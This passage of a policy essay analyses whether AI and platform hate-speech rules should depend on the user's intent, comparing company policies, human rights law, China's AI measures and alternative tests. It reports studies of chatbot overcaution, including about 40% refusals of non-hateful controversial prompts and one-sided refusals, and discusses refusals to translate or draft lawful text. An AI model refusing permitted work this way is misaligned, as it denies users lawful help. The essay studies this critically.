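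Minder and colleagues used another standard to score their finished models' answers to harmful requests. The scorer considers whether a user could copy any part of the reply and use it unchanged to do the harm. The leaflet would probably count against a model under this standard, even if a novelist had asked for it, because anyone could print the text and hand it out. A description of how such leaflets work would get a much safer score.

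| Rule or definition | Does the user's purpose matter? | Exceptions | Must harm be likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, hateful conduct (posts) | Only for claiming an exception | Condemning hate or raising awareness | No |
| Meta, violence and incitement (posts) | Not directly; the post must express a threat or call | Casual or awareness-raising statements | The threat must be credible |
| Google, generative AI policy (2024) | Not expressly | Education, documentary, science, art | No |
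| Anthropic, usage policy (2025) | Not expressly, though "incite" suggests it | None in the rule itself | No |
| OpenAI, "hate" moderation category | No | None in the category itself | No |
| xAI, acceptable use policy (2025) | No specific hate rule; local law may require intent | Depends on local law | Depends on local law |
| MLCommons, hate hazard | No | None in the short definition | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues, from the 2018 manual | Yes, as readers perceive it | Casual use of slurs | No |
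| Agarwal and colleagues, o3 from one prompt | No | None stated | For incitement only |
| Agarwal and colleagues, o3 with simulated experts | No | Listing slurs for study, for example | No |
| Minder and colleagues, training rule | Only through the exceptions | Documentation, counter-arguments, education | No |

Intent matters more in these rules than the second column suggests, because many of the exceptions depend on purpose. A leaflet written for a novel can have the same wording as real propaganda, so a company that exempts art has to look at the surrounding text, believe what the user says or guess. Likely harm plays a smaller part in the rules than intent does. Most of them would cover a hateful sentence that nobody is likely to act on, whereas the Rabat test would leave that sentence out of the criminal law even if its author meant to cause harm.

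### The bypass strategy

*The Bypass Strategy* (2024) argues that Britain's Online Safety Act gives platforms a reason to write rules broader than the criminal law. A platform can ban a wider class of posts in its terms of service and remove the illegal ones along with the rest, without having to infer each poster's state of mind.

In its draft guidance, Ofcom said openly that the Act did not require platforms to judge whether a post was illegal if their own terms, properly applied, achieved the same result. Ofcom had written 390 pages on how to judge illegality, but it assumed that most services would rely on their own terms instead.

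A platform would understandably want to avoid judging intent. *The Bypass Strategy* cites a man who joked on Twitter in 2010 about blowing up Robin Hood Airport. Courts convicted him, and he did not clear his name until 2012, whereas a moderator has seconds to decide the same question. The article therefore argues for broad rules over legal judgements on every post, and adds that broad rules let a company enforce the same standards worldwide.

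The article warns that cautious companies could remove too many posts. A platform afraid of hosting posts that assist illegal immigration could ban all discussion of Channel crossings and delete posts by keyword. Parliament could never pass such a ban, but the threat of fines might encourage companies to adopt one. To reduce that risk, the article suggests that Ofcom specify how much error it will tolerate and publish model terms of service that go no further than the Act requires. It also stresses that this over-removal might never happen.

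Later practice supports the prediction about intent better than the prediction about breadth. Meta's rules left intent out, but they had done so for years. Well before the Act became law in October 2023, Facebook had introduced its blackface rule (in August 2020) and the Knin reviewers had been told not to evaluate intent. AI companies wrote similar rules even though much of what a chatbot tells a user in private falls outside the Act's duties on user-generated content. The number of posts and prompts explains this pattern better than British law does.

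By contrast, Meta narrowed its policy on hateful conduct on 7 January 2025. According to the Oversight Board, reviewers could still remove a post calling a religious group "killers", but the new guidance allowed a post claiming that members of the group "kill". Neither version of the policy depends on what the poster meant. The narrowing fits the article's observation that companies also face public pressure to leave posts up.

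This evidence comes from one company and from cases the Board selected because they raised difficult questions. It would not show whether a smaller platform was quietly deleting lawful posts to avoid trouble. For AI companies, the equivalent of over-removal is a refusal, which is easier to test because anyone can type the prompts.

### What models refuse to write

In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 140 prompts on controversial subjects. None of the prompts asked for hate speech, but the chatbots refused about 40% of them. All six declined to write a post opposing the participation of transgender women in women's sports tournaments, while most agreed to write one in favour. The researchers blamed vague company policies on hate speech and misinformation. The test can't separate the effects of written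 policy and training, but the uneven refusals are good evidence that the chatbots were reacting to the topic and the side taken, since nobody had expressed a wish to harm.

The 40% figure is out of date. Companies have since replaced the models and rewritten several of the policies, and in October 2025 the same think tank found that newer models were generally more willing to answer such requests.

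The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four AI models for bias in a March 2025 report. It had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 each rate their agreement with statements about Jews, Israel and conspiracy theories 8,600 times. It reported bias in all four, with the most in Llama, the smallest and oldest. All four models are now obsolete, and the test measured the opinions they express when told to give a rating, not whether they would write text that incites hatred.

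The ADL's later index, published in January 2026, is more relevant. It used more than 25,000 conversations, some with several turns and some with documents or images, to score how well each model recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist material. Out of 100, Claude scored 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. The tests took place in 2025, so the scores describe earlier versions of these products. Still, the gap between Claude and Grok is too large to dismiss as noise, and it shows how much a company's choices can matter when nearly all the rules ignore intent.

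A high score on that index does not necessarily mean that a model would help the novelist. If a test rewards a model for rejecting hateful material, a model that refused both her and the man in case A might score higher than one that helped her write her scene. The think tank's prompts have the reverse weakness, because a model that wrote anything for anyone would pass. To find out whether purpose affects a model's response, researchers have to change only the reason for a request, as OpenSafeIntent does. OpenSafeIntent finds that models stay consistently safe on hate, but a safe reply can be unhelpful, so the finding does not show how often the novelist would get her scene.

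## Do rules without intent depart from human rights law?

Under the Rabat test, a court could not convict the novelist in case B, yet a chatbot may refuse to write her leaflet. Critics could make three complaints about rules that allow this. The rules may restrict more speech than human rights law permits. They may also restrict speech without the law's reason for doing so. Incitement law exists to stop people from turning an audience against a group, but a rule about wording applies even when nobody is trying to do that. Finally, if moderators and judges get used to ignoring intent in AI-generated text, they may start to ignore it when they judge people.

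### What the intent requirement protects

The intent requirement protects people who repeat hateful words without advocating hatred. David Kaye, who later held La Rue's post as the UN's independent expert on free expression, wrote in his 2019 report to the General Assembly on online hate speech that Article 20(2) applies only to the advocate. He added that someone who shares examples of incitement to report on it "is not to be silenced" under that article or any other part of human rights law. He extended the same protection to a person who argues for an offensive interpretation of a religious teaching or a historical event.

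Requiring intent also makes punishment fair, since people usually deserve less blame for effects they did not want. And it protects heated speech. Angry people exaggerate, and if speakers could go to prison for whatever a listener did next, they would have to avoid saying anything that the most violent person in the crowd might act on.

The concern about fair punishment largely disappears when a model refuses a request, because a refusal does not convict or fine anyone. But closing a user's account or reporting her to the police is much closer to a penalty, so the company should first consider what she was trying to do. Kaye similarly recommends that companies match their response to the severity of a violation and to whether the user has broken the rules before.

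Separating advocacy from scholarship and satire still matters because it protects the user. A historian who asks a model to explain wartime propaganda is doing work worth protecting, even though the model is not. A rule can make some of these distinctions from the text alone, since an explanation that quotes and analyzes a poster is visibly different from the poster. Satire is harder to distinguish because it can look almost exactly like what it mocks.

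The argument about heated speech can still apply to a model that does not tone down its words for fear of prison, because its provider may fear a fine and its users may have angry things to say. Suppose a woman who has left a strict religious community asks for help with a furious essay about its beliefs. She has the right to publish it because, as Kaye explains, human rights law does not protect beliefs from ridicule, abuse or criticism. A cautious filter could still misclassify her essay as an attack on the believers. That would harm her much less than a prosecution, but it would deny her help with lawful speech.

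### The argument that the rules depart from the law

People who use AI systems have human rights, but the systems themselves cannot claim any. Four experts on free expression, who hold posts at the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, took this position in October 2025 in the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They told states that any restriction on seeking, receiving or imparting information must meet the Article 19(3) test, even when it responds to a danger from AI, and must not suppress legitimate satire or political commentary.

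The novelist and the historian are seeking information or ideas, so a state that stopped a model from answering them would have to justify doing so. But the declaration does not make a speaker's intent a condition for restricting AI output.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has examined in more detail when AI-assisted text deserves protection. Its media steering committee adopted the *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in December 2025. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), a text for member governments, followed in March. Neither is binding, and the European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on a case about generative AI.

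Whether AI-assisted expression should have the same protection as other human expression "is still debated", in the Council of Europe's words. It suggests considering:

- whether a person was in charge or the system ran partly or fully by itself;
- how the companies designed the system, and why;
- what the human involved was trying to convey;
- how far the output reflects, transforms or diverges from the user's original intent.

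According to a note, this list assumes that free expression should cover everything a human expresses, whether directly or through a generative AI product. The note adds that this is not intended to give AI-generated content a right of its own.

Under the Rabat test, a speaker's intent is a condition for punishing him, whereas in the Council of Europe's list a user's intent is a reason to treat the output as human expression and protect it. The novelist's leaflet has a good claim to protection because it is close to what she asked for. The claim is weaker for the leaflet in case C, which reflects nothing its user wanted, and for the one in case E, which diverges from the campaign manager's aim. The man in case A can also claim the leaflet as his own expression, but then the ordinary limits on human expression, including incitement law, apply to him. This seems sensible, because it prevents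 anyone from claiming a text as his speech to gain protection and then disowning it when prosecuted.

Kaye accepts that companies do not have the obligations of governments. But under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights they have a responsibility to respect human rights, and he thinks they should use human rights law as their starting point. If their rules differ from international standards, they should explain in advance how and why. For example, he says that a company that bans a derogatory word for an ethnic group should explain its decision in terms of human rights law, because a state could not ban the mere use of the word. If a user asks, a company should also show publicly that a restriction is necessary and proportionate.

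Most of the AI companies' rules would do badly by this standard, since they list forbidden content without discussing intent. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least published their reasons for relying less on guesses about what a user wants. Those reasons concern evidence and harm more than human rights law, but they would help a critic judge whether the difference from that law is justified.

Kaye also recommends three steps that the law professor Evelyn Aswad proposed for applying the necessity requirement. A company should first look for tools that protect people without interfering with speech. It should then choose the least intrusive tool, and finally check that it works. A model that receives the novelist's request can ask what the leaflet is for, write the scene around it, or refuse. Under Aswad's steps, a company that trains the model to refuse immediately should be able to explain why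 neither of the other responses would be enough.

Kaye thinks the Rabat test's six factors "should have weight" in companies' decisions, but that companies need not apply them as a criminal court would. He also wanted human reviewers to evaluate a speaker's intent, because the automated systems of 2019 were bad at judging context. Models have since become far better at this, which weakens his argument, but they still cannot determine from one prompt what a user will do with the answer.

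A stricter view comes from the Future of Free Speech. In *A framework of first reference*, Mchangama, Alkiviadou and Mendiratta (2021) argue that a platform should strictly consider all six parts of the Rabat test before taking any action against hate speech. They were worried about the growth in removals. Facebook removed 2.5 million pieces of content under its hate speech rules in the first quarter of 2018, and 22.3 million in the third quarter of 2021.

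Those figures are weak evidence because the increase could reflect stricter rules, better detection or more hateful posts, and they don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful. Still, a ninefold increase in three and a half years is a fair reason to want some limit on what companies remove.

A model could hardly apply the full Rabat test to a private prompt, because most of the six factors concern speech that someone has already published. If a company had to establish all six before its model could refuse, the model would have to write the leaflet for almost anyone. The proposal makes much more sense for public posts, including posts by bots.

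Mchangama and colleagues acknowledge that human rights law needs adapting for companies, and that their approach would leave up a good deal of content that many people would find hateful. They also cite Susan Benesch, a researcher on speech and violence, who thinks companies cannot use human rights law "right off the shelf", and Danielle Citron, a law professor, who considers it too flexible to give platforms the clarity they need.

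### The argument that they do not

Article 20(2) sets a minimum, so a rule can go further as long as it satisfies Article 19(3). The Rabat Plan's middle category of expression, which is open to civil or administrative sanctions, depends on this. Kaye agrees that Article 19(3) governs hateful speech that falls short of incitement.

Kaye also insists that states apply the test strictly. The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech defines hate speech as language that attacks or demeans people because of who they are. Kaye thinks a legal ban in those words would be too vague, although the definition may be a good basis for education and other social measures. He adds that "the harsher the penalty", the more clearly a state must show that a restriction is necessary.

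This sliding scale favours the companies, because refusing to write a paragraph is about as mild as a restriction can be. But Kaye also calls the six Rabat factors, which include intent, a useful guide to how public authorities should react to hateful speech that is not incitement. A person's intent can therefore help show whether a restriction is proportionate, even where the law does not require intent.

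Private companies have more freedom than states to choose what they publish. According to ARTICLE 19's *Implementing UN Human Rights Council Resolution 16/18 in the digital sphere* (2023), social media companies are in principle free to restrict content through their contracts with users, though they should respect human rights when doing so. ARTICLE 19 criticises the companies for not making clear how they define incitement, intent and result. This criticism is about clarity, so a company could meet it by stating plainly that it ignores intent.

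A refusal also does not block the user's own words. Kaye objects to laws that make networks filter posts before they appear, because such filters block people's speech without due process and relieve the state of having to justify the restriction. A model's refusal is similar in that it happens before anyone has read the text. But the novelist can still write the leaflet herself, ask a different model or pay a ghostwriter, and no human rights treaty obliges a ghostwriter to accept the job.

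The comparison with a ghostwriter is less convincing when the words already exist. If a model refuses to translate a wartime leaflet that the historian cannot read, it prevents her from receiving information that somebody published eighty years ago. A word processor that refused to correct the spelling in the angry woman's essay would interfere with her own speech. A company whose model refuses to translate, edit or compose such text therefore has more to justify than one whose model refuses only to compose it.

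Refusals also become more serious when there are few alternatives. The Council of Europe warns that dominant companies could gain significant control over expression through the rules they build into their models, and that guardrails can in the worst case amount to censorship. It considers harm to free expression particularly likely when moderation is automatic, lacks human oversight and overlooks parody, satire or art. It also recognises that too little moderation can let hate speech spread. Several projects track incidents involving AI, but the Council says there is still a considerable gap in monitoring undue restrictions on expression. If every major model refused the historian, the harm to her research could therefore go unnoticed.

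### How much of the complaint remains

Even a state could restrict some hateful text without proving intent, so a company can leave intent out of its rules and still respect human rights. These rules do restrict too much in particular cases, such as the refusal to translate the historian's text, but they are not too restrictive in general.

The complaint about the law's reason for restricting speech is stronger. A rule can reasonably drop the intent requirement if something else connects the text to a harm, but most of the companies' rules require neither intent nor likely harm.

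A company could answer that hateful text does harm even without violence. Kaye himself suggests that companies consider whether online hatred interferes with other people's free expression, access to information, privacy or right to vote. A public bot that keeps insulting a minority may well drive members of that minority out of a discussion. This hardly applies to a private reply to a novelist, since no member of the minority has to read it. A rule that treats public and private output alike needs another reason to cover private output, such as the risk that the user will publish it.

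There is less evidence that rules for machines have changed how anyone judges people. Meta left intent out of its rules for human posts years before chatbots became popular, so any influence has probably run from social networks to AI companies. Rules for machines still realistically could affect how people are judged, because a network often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a post. If a legislature told networks to ignore intent only for AI-generated posts, moderators who could not recognise those posts would probably ignore intent for everyone.

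Kaye's successor, Irene Khan, repeated in her final report of 11 June 2026 that restrictions on expression must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, according to the CADE Project's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’* reports her view that international human rights law has no gaps and that governments lack the political will to act on it.

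Khan was writing about the power of states and technology companies in general, and at that level she seems right. If a bot's hateful reply has no advocate behind it, states have no duty to prohibit it, but they are still allowed to restrict it.

### When a government orders the refusal

If a government demands the same refusal, it raises a much more serious legal question. Kaye's first principle for governments is that they should not use internet companies to limit expression that they could not lawfully limit themselves. He applies this to threats as well as legislation.

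China has gone furthest in writing such orders for generative AI. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites subversion of state power or secession, harms the national image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

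Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, which settles a question Western lawyers are still debating. The provider is responsible for the output regardless of what the user or anyone at the company intended. In these rules "incite" describes the text, so officials do not have to identify a person who incited.

A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for the rules. Providers needed at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. They also needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those. A national standard replaced this one in November 2025. The limit on refusals is a good idea and other countries could copy it, but it does little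 for a dissident whose questions are among those the model should refuse.

Part of the Chinese list is easy to defend because China is a party to the racial discrimination convention, which obliges it to act against incitement to racial discrimination. China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Articles 19 and 20 do not bind it as they bind states that have ratified it. Much of the list would fail under those articles. Kaye gives "subversion of State power" as an example of an unlawful basis for restricting expression, and protecting the national image is not one of the aims in Article 19(3).

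Adding an intent requirement would not fix this. A rule that applied only to users who meant to damage China's image would still punish criticism of the government. Without an intent requirement, the rules also cover a student who asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings out of curiosity, but their main fault is the list of forbidden subjects.

Democratic governments have to meet the same test. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which EU law has since largely replaced, allowed fines of up to €50 million for social networks that failed to deal properly with illegal posts. Kaye thought the act was a good-faith response to a real problem, but he doubted that it complied with human rights law, because the criminal provision on incitement that it relied on did not define "incite" or "hatred". He also thought companies should face liability only after an independent court had ruled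 on the content.

Similar objections could apply if British ministers used their new power to make chatbots refuse to produce text likely to stir up hatred. Such regulations would not breach Article 19(3) merely by leaving out intent, but ministers would need to define the forbidden text clearly and show that milder measures were not enough. Fines for harmful answers, with no penalty for needless refusals, would give companies a strong incentive to refuse the novelist. Media Rights Agenda reports Khan's warning that regulation can be used to suppress lawful expression if it lacks independence and transparency.

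### Four replacements for the speaker's intent

A legislature or company that wants to keep some limit on its rules could ask another question in place of the missing intent. It could ask whether a person's intent can be attributed to the output, whether a human who published the same text in the same place would be inciting, what effect the text is likely to have, or whether the provider took reasonable care. The table applies each question to the leaflet in the five cases. "Yes" means the answer supports restricting the leaflet or holding someone responsible for it.

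| Case | Attributed intent | Human publisher | Likely effect | Provider's negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a man posts it to move his neighbours to act | Yes, his own | Yes | Yes, if readers might act on it | Only if the safeguards were careless |
| B: a novelist keeps it for her book | No | No | No | No, but a nervous provider may refuse her |
| C: a public bot posts it unprompted | No | Yes | Depends on the readers and the mood in the town | Yes, if reasonable testing would have prevented it |
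| D: an operator told his bot to write such leaflets | Yes, the operator's | Yes, if the bot posts publicly | Depends on who reads it | Only if the provider ignored warning signs |
| E: an agent posts it from a campaign's account | No, unless a moderator misjudges the manager | Yes | Probably, if readers trust the campaign | Yes, if the agent lacked a reasonable check |
| Where it restricts too much | Text that a moderator wrongly traces to a hateful person | Satire or research that looks sincere | True reports that could provoke violence | Harmless requests that worry the company |
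| Where it restricts too little | Dangerous text that nobody wanted | False rumours that a decent person might repeat | Degrading text that leads to no violence | Hateful text from a careful provider |

Attributed intent is closest to the Rabat test and is the safest basis for a penalty, because it requires a real person with a real aim. It therefore cannot deal with cases C and E, where nobody had such an aim.

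The human publisher is imaginary and has no mind to investigate, so the question is what aim a reasonable reader would infer if a person had posted these words at this moment to this audience. In case C, someone who answered a question about market hours by urging people to drive out a minority would certainly seem to be inciting them. Readers can infer an intention that does not exist, as prosecutors did with the invented posts in the German study by Zufall and colleagues. That error would be serious in a criminal trial, but it does much less damage when it only leads to the removal of a bot's post.

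This approach also answers two of the complaints about intent-free rules. It does not restrict machine text more than the same text from a person, and it does not give moderators a separate, harsher standard that might spread to human speech. It is hardest to apply to private chats, where there is no publication to imagine. A human ghostwriter who supplied the leaflet without asking questions might be careless, but would not be inciting anyone. The approach therefore suits bots that post in public but helps little with the prompts in cases A and B.

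It also misses some dangerous text. On the night of the Southport murders, a decent person could have repeated the rumour that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, believing it to be true. He would not have been inciting anyone, so neither would a bot that posted the same words, although the rumour helped to cause riots.

A test of likely effect could cover that rumour. Benesch coined the term "dangerous speech" for expression with, in the words Kaye quotes, a "capacity to catalyse violence by one group against another". She assesses the message, the speaker's influence, the audience's fears, the social and historical context, and the medium. Her method overlaps heavily with the Rabat test but does not require intent, so it fits a machine rather well. A chatbot may even count as an influential speaker if people rely on it for facts. Benesch meant the idea to help prevent violence, which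 may mean answering a rumour quickly instead of banning it.

Banning text based only on its likely effect has a serious flaw, because it would let the most violent readers decide what everyone else may know. A true report that a murderer belonged to a minority might also set off a riot. Kaye writes that human rights law contains no "heckler's veto", meaning that hostile listeners cannot silence a speaker by reacting badly. A likely-effect rule therefore needs an exception for accurate reporting, and should probably apply only in emergencies. Dangerous speech is also narrower than Article 20(2) in one respect, because it concerns only violence, while the treaty also covers incitement to discrimination and hostility. For example, a bot might persuade landlords to reject tenants of one religion without causing any violence.

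Under a negligence standard, which Ayres and Balkin propose for AI in general, liability depends on the provider's conduct. This works well for cases C and E, where better testing or a request for approval before posting might have prevented the leaflet. In case D it focuses on the provider, although the operator who gave the instructions is much more to blame. It also tends to make companies cautious towards the novelist, unless courts treat needless refusals as negligent too.

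A negligence test is not enough to decide whether the leaflet should stay online. Even a bot that its provider has tested thoroughly may post a call to drive out a minority on the day of a riot. Nobody would then owe damages, but the leaflet would still be online, so a network would need a separate rule about the text to remove it.
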